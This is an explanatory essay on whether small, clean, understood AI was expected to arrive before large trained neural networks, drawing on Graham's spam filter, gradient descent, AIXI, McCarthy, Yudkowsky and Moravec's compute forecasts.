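# Would understandable AI come first? The forecast of small, clean AI and the arrival of large trained networks

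## What it means for an AI to be small, clean and understood

For several decades, some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) expected that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have a compact design and that its builders would know why it worked. AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are instead very large neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusted against examples until the outputs were good. Their makers only partly understand the result.

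How wrong the old expectation was depends on exactly what it claimed. "Small", "clean" and "understood" are separate properties, and "small" has several meanings. Spam filters are a good example for distinguishing these ideas, because programmers have built such filters in very different ways and the simpler ones fit on a page.

### A spam filter built three ways

The most direct way to build a spam filter is to write rules that describe spam. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Graham (2002) describes spending about six months writing such rules. A single rule that blocked any message containing the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (good messages wrongly blocked). But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and each time he tightened the rules, they blocked more good mail.

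A filter of this sort is hand-coded, meaning that people wrote it rule by rule and can say what each rule does. It is also a kludge, a working system patched together without a unifying principle. Rules about capital letters, exclamation marks and "Dear Friend" have nothing in common except that spammers did those things. People could also write every rule by hand and still not understand the whole filter. Some filters gave points for each suspicious feature and added them into a score, and Graham complained that nobody, including the developer, knew what the score meant. For example, it was unclear how many points an email should get for the word "sex".

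So he stopped writing rules and counted words instead. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones, and had a program count how often each word occurred in each pile. From the counts the program worked out, for every word, the probability that a message containing it is spam:

p = (b / B) / (b / B + 2g / G)

Here b is the number of times the word occurs in spam and B the number of spam messages; g and G are the same for good mail. The 2 is a deliberate bias against false positives. A word that occurred 40 times in the spam and 5 times in the good mail would get 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

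P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

For just two words with spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, the formula gives 0.9997, and anything above 0.9 counts as spam. Statisticians call the method naive Bayes because it combines evidence using Bayes' rule and naively treats each word as independent of the others. Words are not independent, but the method still worked. Graham reported that it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no false positives, though this was on one person's mail, with a filter fitted to that person.

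This filter is learned. Graham chose the formula and a few settings, but the counts determined the probability for each word, and some of the results surprised him. The term "ff0000", the web code for bright red, turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. He could still read the filter and see how it reached a score. One unusual spam scored 0.9027, just over the threshold. "Madam", "promotion" and "republic" each had a probability of 0.99, while "shortest", at 0.047, lowered the score. He could explain where the numbers came from ("madam" from "Dear Sir or Madam", "republic" mostly from Nigerian scam letters). He could also see that the filter was wrong about "enter", which had a probability of 0.91 because it appears in unsubscribe instructions but was used innocently in this message.

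A system can therefore be learned without being opaque. A system is opaque when people can observe its behaviour but cannot read the reasons for it from its parts. The word-count filter is not opaque, because every number in it belongs to one word and has a stated meaning, and the rule for combining the numbers takes one line. This simplicity limits what it can detect. It cannot distinguish "special offers" from "this approach offers", a weakness Graham hoped to fix by counting pairs of words. It also depends on single words carrying a good deal of evidence, whereas a single pixel carries almost none about what a photograph shows.

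Gmail no longer relies on a table of words with a probability beside each. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reported that Google had trained a large language model, a big neural network for handling text, on phishing, malware and spam, and that this model alone blocked 20% more spam than before. The figure is Google's own, but there is no reason to doubt that the model blocked more spam. An engineer who opens a network of this kind finds a great many unlabelled weights, each of which plays some part in handling many different messages.

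In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasted language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), people design the rules of training, not the particular behaviours that result. Networks vary in how opaque they are, and researchers can read parts of some, but doing so takes research rather than the minute needed to read Graham's table.

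### How training sets a weight

Gradient descent trains nearly all current neural networks. It repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose a toy spam filter multiplies the number of exclamation marks in a message by a weight w, and should output 1 for spam. If w is 0.2 and a spam message has 2 exclamation marks, the output is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If we measure the error as the square of the difference between the output and 1, it is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.

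Would a slightly larger w help? Raising it to 0.201 gives an output of 0.402 and an error of about 0.3576, so the error falls by about 2.4 times the nudge. That ratio, with its sign, is the gradient: −2.4. (Calculus gives it directly, as 2 × (0.4 − 1) × 2.) The update rule is to subtract the gradient times a small number, the learning rate, here 0.05:

new w = 0.2 − 0.05 × (−2.4) = 0.32

The output is now 0.64 and the error is about 0.13. Another step takes w to 0.392 and the error below 0.05. These steps set the value for an exclamation mark without anyone choosing it.

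A real network has many weights, and each gets its own gradient. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in one pass by working backwards from the error and multiplying the rates of change along each path. *microgpt*, published by the AI researcher Karpathy in 2026, fits the network, backpropagation, a refined form of gradient descent and the loop that repeats the process into 200 lines of code with no outside libraries. The program reads 32,000 first names and learns to predict each next letter. It starts with 4,192 random weights. After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, its average error has fallen from about 3.3, equivalent to blind guessing, to about 2.37, and it can produce plausible new names such as "karia" and "vialan". The weights now reflect that "q" and "u" go together, although no line of the program mentions either letter.

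### Why a short procedure can produce something huge

Those 200 lines are a learning procedure, a short program that adjusts a system in response to data. The 4,192 numbers it produces, arranged as the code specifies, are a trained network. When people argue about whether AI is "simple", often one side means the procedure and the other means the network.

The procedure can stay short because it applies the same instruction to every weight. The number of weights is set near the top of the file, and changing a few digits there makes the network a thousand times larger without lengthening the code. Karpathy lists the many things that differ in a commercial system with hundreds of billions of weights, from the chips to the mixing of the training text, and maintains that none of them alters the core algorithm.

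Running a trained network also takes little code. *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2* (Carlini, 2023) presents a program that runs GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The program contains everything essential, Carlini wrote, "except for the actual model weights", which it loads from a separate file. The biggest version of GPT-2 has about 1.6 billion weights. At four bytes each, they fill about 6.4 gigabytes, roughly two million times the size of the program.

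Most of the content in a language model's weights comes from the text it was trained on. But AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned chess without any human games. It started with only the rules and a learning procedure, both of which are short. It played against itself, reached superhuman strength, and ended up with megabytes of weights.

A standard measure makes the puzzle exact. The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces the thing and then halts:

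K(x) = the smallest |p| such that running program p outputs x

A million characters of "01" repeated have a tiny description length, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the flips themselves. Switching programming languages changes the description length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string. No general method can compute the length of the shortest program for a string, but the length of any program that prints the string is an upper bound.

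AlphaZero's weights are small by this measure, because a short program could regenerate them all, given enough time. The program would need only the rules of chess, the learning procedure and the seed for its random numbers. A program that rebuilt a language model's weights by retraining would also have to contain the training text, or a compressed version of it, so short training code doesn't guarantee that the weights have a short description.

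*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that calling AlphaZero's weights nearly free of information misses the point, because description length ignores running time. For anyone with limited time, having the AlphaZero procedure differs from having the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips. The paper proposes instead measuring how much structure a learner can extract within a time limit, and one of its experiments shows why the limit matters. The experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of on-off cells that all update at once, each according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to identify any one. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained neural networks to predict the final row from the first. The networks soon predicted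 rule 15 perfectly, with little to learn, but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving as they got more computing power, and learned more structure as they did.

The three rules are equally short, but what a predictor with little time to compute has to store about them differs greatly. A large network can therefore be the quick way to handle something that has a very short description. This doesn't show that today's networks need to be as large as they are. Finzi and colleagues also point out that counting the bits in the stored weights can greatly overstate the information in them, particularly when a large network has trained on relatively little data.

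### Four claims and a wish

The forecast of compact, comprehensible AGI contains four claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the rest.

One is that capable AI would be small. This needs a noun: small code, few weights, or little computing power. They vary independently. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, described another Karpathy project, a complete ChatGPT-style system in about 8,000 lines of code, which costs about $100 to train to the point of holding a conversation: four hours on eight rented chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and several months, with the same core algorithm. Somebody who predicted short code can point to microgpt. Somebody who predicted that the finished system would be small, counting everything it had learned, cannot, and the finished system is what does the work. (The argument from the human genome, a short recipe for a large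 brain, turns on the same distinction.)

A clean system rests on a few general principles, and a small system is not necessarily clean. Graham's hand-written rules were short but a kludge. His word-count filter had a clean principle, but it contained a long table of accidental facts about his correspondence, such as that people who wrote to him about the programming language Lisp were never selling anything.

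Understanding depends on a system's builders as well as the system itself, and being small or clean does not guarantee it. Rule 30 is an extremely small and clean program that anyone can learn in a minute, but no one knows a quick way to predict what it will do many steps later without running it. A big payroll program may be full of messy special cases, yet a patient reader can trace every line. There are also levels of understanding. Amodei notes that people understand snowflakes and economies in principle but not in detail. Much the same is true of his company's models, whose engineers know how they trained the network but cannot say why it produced a particular sentence.

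The last claim is that small, clean, understood AI would arrive before any opaque system of similar ability. It is the only one of the four claims that can be refuted by when the systems arrive. If someone builds a small, clean, fully understood AGI in 2060, after an opaque system of similar ability, that will show such AI was possible all along, but the claim about order will still be false.

Believing any of these four claims is different from wanting it to be true. A person can want AI that people understand and still expect to get something else. Amodei considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how very powerful AI works, and he wrote that about systems he says nobody understands. He hopes researchers will learn to read large trained networks, which would not have to be small or hand-coded. A person can also predict a compact AGI without welcoming it, since such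 a short program would be easy to copy and hard to keep from anybody.

### The shift to trained networks, 2012 to 2020

Neural networks and gradient descent are both decades older than the systems that made them dominant. The main dates are these.

- 2012: A neural network from the University of Toronto, with about 60 million weights, won ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Allowed five guesses per picture, it missed the right label about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up.
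- 2017: Researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design in which each position in a text can draw directly on other positions. GPT-2 and microgpt are both transformers.
- 2020: OpenAI researchers reported that the error of a language model falls along a smooth curve as its weights, its training text and its computing power grow. The same year the company presented GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had the year before.

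## The case that intelligence must be understood before it can be built

Before trained networks took over, it seemed natural that a program could do only what its designers understood. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, held nearly this view. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the abilities of programs matched the mental mechanisms their designers understood well enough to put in. When people beat computers at some task, or a computer needed a vast amount of calculation to keep up with them, he took it as proof that the designers were missing a mechanism. He thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level AI, if only somebody had known how to program them.

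Much of McCarthy's evidence came from board games. A person looking at a Go position splits it into smaller fights, thinks about each, and then works out how they affect one another. Nobody knew how to program that, and in 2007 Go programs were very bad. Chess programs couldn't do it either, but they could compensate with more computation, many millions of times more in the case of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. McCarthy thought this a poor sort of success, and wrote that it was as if geneticists had spent the years after 1910 breeding fruit flies for races.

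### The logic programme, and neats against scruffies

McCarthy had proposed his own approach in 1959, a program that would store all its knowledge, including its goals, as sentences in a mathematical language. It would choose an action by deducing that the action would achieve a goal.

An example in a set of slides by McCarthy (2004) shows what such knowledge looks like. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but people take conclusions back all the time. Told that Tweety is a bird, they conclude that Tweety flies, and on hearing that Tweety is a penguin they change their minds. McCarthy handled this with five sentences, which come to roughly this in English:

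- A thing does not fly, unless it is abnormal in respect 1.
- Birds are abnormal in respect 1.
- A bird flies, unless it is abnormal in respect 2.
- Penguins are abnormal in respect 2.
- A penguin does not fly, unless it is abnormal in respect 3.

The program then assumes as little abnormality as the sentences permit, a method McCarthy named circumscription. It follows that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not penguins. A programmer can add ostriches by writing more sentences, without changing the old ones. Anyone who knows the notation can see from the sentences why the program concludes that penguins don't fly.

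In the 1970s researchers began to call people with this taste "neats". Neats built on a single formal method, such as logic, and wanted mathematical reasons to believe their programs were correct. "Scruffies" combined whatever methods worked, entered large amounts of knowledge by hand and tested as they went. Roger Schank, who coined both words, was a scruffy. His programs had scripts for ordinary situations such as a restaurant meal, so a program told that a man ordered lobster and left a big tip could infer that he had eaten the lobster. The two camps disagreed about whether AI would be clean, but they had less reason to disagree about whether programmers would know what was in it, because both wrote their programs largely by hand.

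McCarthy favored logic but did not think it was the only approach that could succeed. In the 2004 slides he said that human-level AI would not come from computers a thousand times faster, more axioms in Cyc (a huge hand-written store of common-sense facts), or bigger neural nets. The field most likely needed fundamental new ideas, which might take 5 years or 500. But he expected that imitating biology, for instance with neural nets, should work eventually if its practitioners took a more general approach. If the logic approach succeeded, people would have learned how to represent the information that is available for achieving goals, whereas a learning or evolutionary system "might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding". In 2007 he called the biological and logical approaches a race in which both racers seemed to be walking.

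### AIXI, an optimal agent in one line

The neat hope has a purer expression than anything McCarthy wrote. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that collects as much reward as possible in an environment it knows nothing about beforehand. In each cycle the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. If it lives for m cycles and has reached cycle k, it chooses this action:

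aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- q is a program that might be generating everything the agent experiences, so each q is a complete theory of the environment. U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The last sum includes only those programs that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly what it has seen so far followed by the particular future it is considering.
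- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight that q receives. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a theory ten bits shorter than its rival counts 1,024 times as much. This turns Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, into a number.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating max and Σ signs do the planning. Each Σ adds up the things the environment might do next, according to their weights, and each max picks the best action at that point. The "arg" at the front means that the result is the action itself and not its score.

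Suppose one cycle remains, the agent can pull a left or a right lever, and only two programs fit its experience. Under a 10-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives none. Under a 12-bit program, the left gives none and the right gives 3. The programs' weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096. Multiplying each reward by its program's weight gives 4/4,096 for left and 3/4,096 for right, so AIXI pulls left. If the right lever's reward were 5, AIXI would pull it even though the 12-bit program is less probable.

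No computer can run AIXI exactly. The last sum in its definition covers infinitely many programs, some of which compute forever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify which ones. Hutter also defined a version limited to programs with a length of at most l bits and a running time of at most t. A computer could run this version in principle, but each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, there are more than 10³⁰ programs to try. Joel Veness and colleagues later built an approximation that uses a far narrower class of theories, and it learned to play noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simplified Pac-Man.

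AIXI shows that a person can state in one line what a general-purpose agent ought to do, without listing human abilities, and can prove theorems about it. But a goal can be short to state and still be hard to reach. "Look at every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose a move that cannot be beaten" is a complete recipe for perfect chess, but it doesn't help anyone build a chess program, because there isn't enough time to follow it. Finzi and colleagues' objection that description length ignores running time also applies here.

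AIXI also has flaws as an ideal. The weights depend on the choice of U, because a program that is short for one universal computer can be long for another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a badly chosen U, AIXI can predict that any departure from some useless routine will lead to disaster, so it never departs from it. A working AIXI would also be clean without being fully understood. Its builders would know the rule it used to choose actions, but nobody would have written or read the programs it had come to rely on.

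### "A complex set of principles"

People can believe that intelligence must be understood before it can be built without expecting a single formula to explain it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of understanding first, began by attacking the search for such a formula. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called intelligence the complex expression of "a complex set of principles". He compared it with the body. A hunter's heart supplies oxygen to organs that do other things, and without it the hunter would die, not just hunt slightly worse. He thought the mind was also a set of specialised parts that work only together.

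He called the opposite attitude physics envy. Physicists had found short equations that explained many different phenomena, and AI researchers kept hoping to do the same. In one project after another, they picked a single feature of the mind, such as parallelism or deduction, and expected the rest to follow. He thought this also explained why researchers reused so little of each other's work. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which could revise its own rules of thumb, produced striking results, but other researchers treated it as a failed theory of intelligence instead of borrowing its parts.

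Yudkowsky's own proposal had five levels, from code up through senses, concepts and thoughts to deliberation. He warned against simplifying the human design too eagerly. Evidence from brain injuries, for example, suggested that the machinery people use to recognise faces also helps them acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise. A designer who cut it as a human peculiarity might lose a more general ability.

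So he forecast AI that its builders would understand, but he did not predict that it would be small or rest on one or two principles. He allowed that a first working mind could be primitive, meaning stupid, but added that even a primitive one might need a tremendous amount of machinery.

### Artificial addition

The same paper contains an early version of the parable that became his most memorable argument. Suppose a research team wants a machine that adds 32-bit numbers but doesn't know how addition works. The team could store every sum separately, which would take about eighteen billion billion entries. A processor applies two small rules to each column of binary digits, from right to left. Each column has three bits, one from each number and one carried from the previous column. The column's sum digit is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and the column carries a 1 to the next if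 at least two of them are.

In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a civilisation whose people add by instinct, as we see by instinct, without understanding how. Their calculators only repeat sums that experts have entered, and return an error for two hundred plus two hundred. People have many plans for improving the calculators, but none involves finding out what addition is. Some want to enter more facts, or to build a machine that learns about numbers from sets of apples or by reading the Web. Others want to evolve an adder, wait until computers are as powerful as brains, scan a brain, or train a neural network that will add without anyone knowing how.

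Yudkowsky's example of a real insight came from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If a burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar, but if you then hear of a small earthquake, a burglar becomes unlikely again. Logicians had invented dozens of systems that allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way, and McCarthy's circumscription was one of them. Probability theory does it without any patching. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one day in 1,000, independently, and that either one always sets off the alarm while nothing else does. Once the alarm sounds, the chance of a burglary is about one half. Once you learn of the earthquake, it falls back to 1 in 1,000, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. McCarthy and Yudkowsky agreed that AI needed an insight of this kind, but Yudkowsky's example made McCarthy's line of work look like the patching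 that came before it.

The parable illustrates the argument that very few of the machines a person could build would be intelligent. Without the key idea, a builder can only guess, by making the machine more like a brain or adding more facts. These guesses will almost certainly fail, however reasonable each one sounds.

This is persuasive if the builder has to do the aiming, but much less so if the builder can set up a process that measures each miss and corrects for it, as gradient descent does. Yudkowsky himself had called the comparison with addition partly unfair in 2002. He wrote that the regularities in a big table of sums are real and that simple methods could detect them, so even a Martian reading the table could work out that it was about arithmetic. A learning procedure might be able to do the same.

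*The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) praises the parable but concedes that it has aged badly, since language models got their abilities by a route much like the ones it mocks. A reader commenting on the essay replied that Yudkowsky's subject was confusion, not feasibility: a network that can add may still teach nobody what addition is. That is a fair defence of the parable, but it comes at a price. If the lesson is only that such methods bring no understanding, then the parable gives no reason to expect an understood system to arrive first. (What Yudkowsky meant as a forecast is a separate dispute.)

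### Birds, aeroplanes and five ways to avoid the problem

Yudkowsky's *Failure By Analogy* (2008) attacks the most popular reason for expecting neural networks to work, which was that brains are made of neurons. It compares this reasoning to that of an alchemist who puts a yellow glaze on lead because gold is yellow, which does not turn the lead into gold. Yudkowsky thought that artificial networks of the time resembled brains about as closely as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and he asked why anyone should compare them to a human brain rather than an earthworm's.

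He argued that people had made the same mistake about flight when they built machines with flapping wings. The Wright brothers looked at birds, but he was fairly confident that their final calculations did not mention any. They could have explained to someone who had never seen a bird that their aircraft stayed up because its wings pushed air downward as it moved forward. By contrast, someone who says that 10¹⁷ operations a second will produce intelligence, because the brain performs that many, cannot explain why without mentioning brains. Ford (2019) later drew the same parallel in a talk on AI, pointing out that the Wrights asked about lift and stability rather than feathers.

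Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, then listed five proposals that he kept hearing:

1. Buy a supercomputer that performs as many operations as the brain, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for the Internet to become so complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Enter a very large number of common-sense facts and let the computer reason about them.
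4. Scan a human brain in detail and duplicate its parts.
5. Evolve an AI, as natural selection evolved people, with a really huge amount of computing power.

He saw these all as ways to believe that you can build an AI without understanding how intelligence works. He added that this belief is not necessarily false, because copying a brain and evolving an AI would both eventually succeed. Evolution, however, might require a computer the size of the Moon and the simulation of a quintillion planets.

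He did not say the same of neural networks, and this leaves a gap in the argument. Evolution works without understanding, by keeping the changes that help, generation after generation. Gradient descent also accumulates small improvements, and it does so without relying on chance mutations. If a blind search can produce a mind, the question is how much computing power the search needs, and we cannot settle that by appealing to a general principle about the value of understanding.

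A commenter under *Failure By Analogy* made a similar point about brain copying. The commenter wrote that scientists would manage both brain copying and "fully-understood-AGI" given enough time, so the question is which they are likely to manage first.

Yudkowsky also had a separate argument. Even if you could build an AI without knowing how it works, he told the character defending neural networks in his dialogue, you would have no grounds for predicting that it would do anything good. In a companion post, *Failure By Affective Analogy*, he asked builders to hold themselves to an even higher standard when judging whether an AI would have goodwill than when judging whether it would work at all. The success of trained networks does not refute this argument, but the argument gives only a reason to want understanding to come first, and no reason to expect that it will.

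Yudkowsky's case for expecting compact insights into intelligence rested mostly on the history of science. He argued that alchemists memorised great numbers of recipes without knowing that they lacked chemistry, and that everything became easier once people had it. The economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long debate in 2008, answered that some systems are just a mass of details. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time. The next day he wrote that he had worn himself out on a walk trying to work out why he believed that so much of the AI problem came down to large insights.

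### The balloon that flew on a wrong theory

The history of flight may not support him. The Montgolfier brothers, two French paper makers, built a working aircraft with the wrong theory of why it flew. In November 1783 one of their balloons carried two men over Paris for about 25 minutes. The brothers thought smoke lifted the balloon, so they burned straw and wool to make plenty of it. In fact the balloon rose because hot air is less dense than the cold air around it, and the smoke didn't help.

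The balloon's inventors lacked a correct account of why it rose, but they knew that light fabric reliably rises over a fire, and they could test this on small models. Yudkowsky claimed that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly. No inventor knew that little, since people had watched leaves, kites and smoke for thousands of years. The flight analogy is true if it means only that builders need some regularity they can rely on, but that does not count against trained networks. The balloon is a counterexample to the stronger claim that builders need a correct account of why the thing works.

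Even the Wrights fit the argument less well than they seem to. They estimated lift with a formula that they had inherited from earlier engineers:

L = k × V² × S × C

Here L is the lift, V the speed of the air, S the area of the wing, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for air. The usual value of k was 0.005 (for pounds, miles an hour and square feet). When the Wrights' 1901 glider produced far less lift than this predicted, they built a wind tunnel, tested up to 200 small wings, and settled on a k of about 0.0033. They could calculate the amount of lift with the formula, but it didn't explain what caused the lift. Mathematicians were only then working out the modern theory of lift, and the Wrights did not use it.

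The Wrights' knowledge went far beyond "birds have wings", but it had something in common with the smooth curves that OpenAI reported in 2020 for the error of language models. In both cases, engineers could plan a bigger machine from measurements without a deep theory of why the measurements came out as they did. The Wrights were better off in one way, because they measured lift, which was what they cared about, whereas a model's average error is little help in predicting what it will do in a particular case.

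Understanding still has value. The balloon whose makers understood it was better than the Montgolfiers', although it was not the first to carry people. Ten days after the Montgolfier flight, the physicist Jacques Charles took off from Paris in a balloon filled with hydrogen, which he chose because he knew it was much lighter than air. He and a companion flew for about two hours and covered some 36 kilometres, about four times as far as the Montgolfier flight.

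### The 2025 version: intelligible in principle

By 2025 it was clear that powerful AI could be built without a theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended a narrower claim, that people could still come to understand intelligence, in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that the field made its recent progress by "growing" AIs after years of failed attempts to understand intelligence, but they give four reasons to think it can be understood.

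Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the poor record of claims that something is beyond understanding. Lord Kelvin, one of the great physicists of his time, wrote in 1903 that biologists were coming to accept a vital principle beyond physical and chemical forces, and he was wrong. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, another page of the supplement, concludes that mystery is a property of questions, not answers. This is a good reason to expect an eventual science of intelligence, but it doesn't show when one will arrive, and they say themselves that such puzzles can take hundreds of years.

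Their next reason is that intelligence has regularities. A bee's brain equips it to build hives but not dams. But people designed nuclear reactors with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes, and evolution had no time to add a part for reactors. Something in the human brain must therefore work across many tasks. The inference is sound, but that something could be a learning procedure, and understanding the procedure would not make what it learned any easier to understand.

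They also point to a gap in what is known about people. Scientists can describe single neurons, and anybody can explain that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice, but very little is known between these two levels of explanation. There must be something to find there, because your mother predicts your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain do, and some patients with amnesia tell the same joke repeatedly, word for word. A calculation that gives the same result every time should have an explanation, though it may be a long one.

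Their main reason is that researchers have already made progress. The right measure of an explanation's simplicity is the length of a computer program that simulates it. "My neighbour is a witch" sounds much simpler than the equations of electromagnetism, but it is a worse explanation because a program that simulates a witch has to include a mind. AIXI uses the same preference for short programs. Statisticians can also calculate exactly how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another by dividing its probability under the first by its probability under the second. Graham's spam filter relied on much the same kind of ratio.

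They add that some AIs are superhuman in a narrow field and fully understood, and give the example of Deep Blue, whose engineers wrote it by hand and could inspect every part. McCarthy had used the same machine as evidence of how little designers understood. The two judgements are compatible, because IBM's engineers knew how their program chose a move but not how a person can play nearly as well with so much less calculation. Deep Blue proves that people can understand a very strong chess player, but not that they can understand general intelligence.

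Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there may be no short, complete description of how ChatGPT works, since the machinery behind a single habit could be spread over a thousand places in the network. They compare it to a burning log. People may never be able to predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away, but they understand what fire is and can make it. Yudkowsky and Soares think scientists could likewise learn the principles of intelligence even if one particular mind remained a mess. They expect that a mature science of intelligence could make AI safe. But they think humanity is nowhere near having one, and they want people to stop the race to superintelligence before trying to develop that science.

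## The case that capable AI would be messy or trained

Many researchers never expected a science of intelligence to arrive before intelligent machines, but they agreed on little else. Some thought AI was held back by slow computers, and others by a lack of knowledge. Some expected people to build the first capable system from a great many parts, while others expected a learning procedure to shape it from data.

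### Moravec and raw power

The roboticist Hans Moravec, then McCarthy's student at Stanford, argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) that AI had been disappointing because its computers were about a million times too weak.

Moravec drew his confidence from biology. Octopuses and people inherited little from their common ancestor beyond a simple net of nerves, yet both lines evolved large brains and good eyes. He described a film in which an octopus found a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probed the bowl several times, retreating in between, then wrapped three tentacles round the bowl and one round the cork, and pulled. If intelligence had evolved more than once without being a goal, Moravec reasoned, engineers should be able to produce it too.

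He based the factor of a million on eyesight. He treated the optic nerve's million fibres as a million-pixel image. The eye handles about ten images a second. From the thickness of the brain's visual area, he guessed that this area applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each image. That makes 10,000 image-wide operations a second. His laboratory's computer took 160 seconds to do one, so it was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

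Moravec also had a reason to expect messy designs. Suppose an engineer must choose between two options for each of 30 components. Testing every combination takes 2³⁰ trials, about a billion. If the engineer instead divides the components into six subassemblies of five, testing each subassembly takes 2⁵ trials, or 192 for all six, and fitting them together might take another 2⁶, or 64. The total is only 256 trials, but the resulting machine is probably bulkier and less efficient than the best possible one. Moravec thought evolution and engineering both face this trade-off.

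He drew a different lesson from flight than Yudkowsky later would. An aircraft with a weak engine needs a superb design, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Builders can then refine the aerodynamics by learning from bad aeroplanes. He expected early AI programs likewise to be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement". He thought they would end up as clever and efficient as anything a theorist could design, and would get there sooner than theorists would.

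McCarthy replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster, though he conceded that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. He also used Moravec's own figures to argue that speed was not the only obstacle. By those figures, understanding one picture would take a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or about two days of computer time. Moravec had already used several times that much, so if speed were the only obstacle, he could have demonstrated a program that understood a picture.

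McCarthy was right that nobody had such a program to run, but finding one can take far more computing than running it once. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 learned from more than a million photographs. At two days per photograph, a single pass through them would have taken over 5,000 years. Moravec came close to this point when he wrote that researchers with more computing power could compare rival schemes by experiment.

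### The dispute over Moravec's dates

Moravec's best-known forecast is in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and people still disagree about what year he gave. In a comment reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky described the forecast as a calculation that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain. Yudkowsky later gave the year as 2010 and treated it as a prediction of AGI itself. Moravec's defenders say he predicted human-level machines for about 2028.

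The book supports the defenders better. It said that, if the trend in prices continued, a computer with the power of a human brain would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and the relevant section's heading gave 40 years as the time to human equivalence. The earlier date was for a single very expensive machine, which Moravec didn't expect AI researchers to have, as he explained in an exchange with Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. AI projects had never had enough money for a supercomputer, and the few that existed mostly went to nuclear weapons designers and codebreakers.

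His estimates did move around. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave his own history of them, which the table combines with the figures from the book. (He remembered the 1988 forecast slightly differently, as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.)

| Year of estimate | Operations a second to match a brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about 10 years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
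| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer, then a $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010, then by 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |

The 1998 figure came from a revised eyesight calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion instructions a second.

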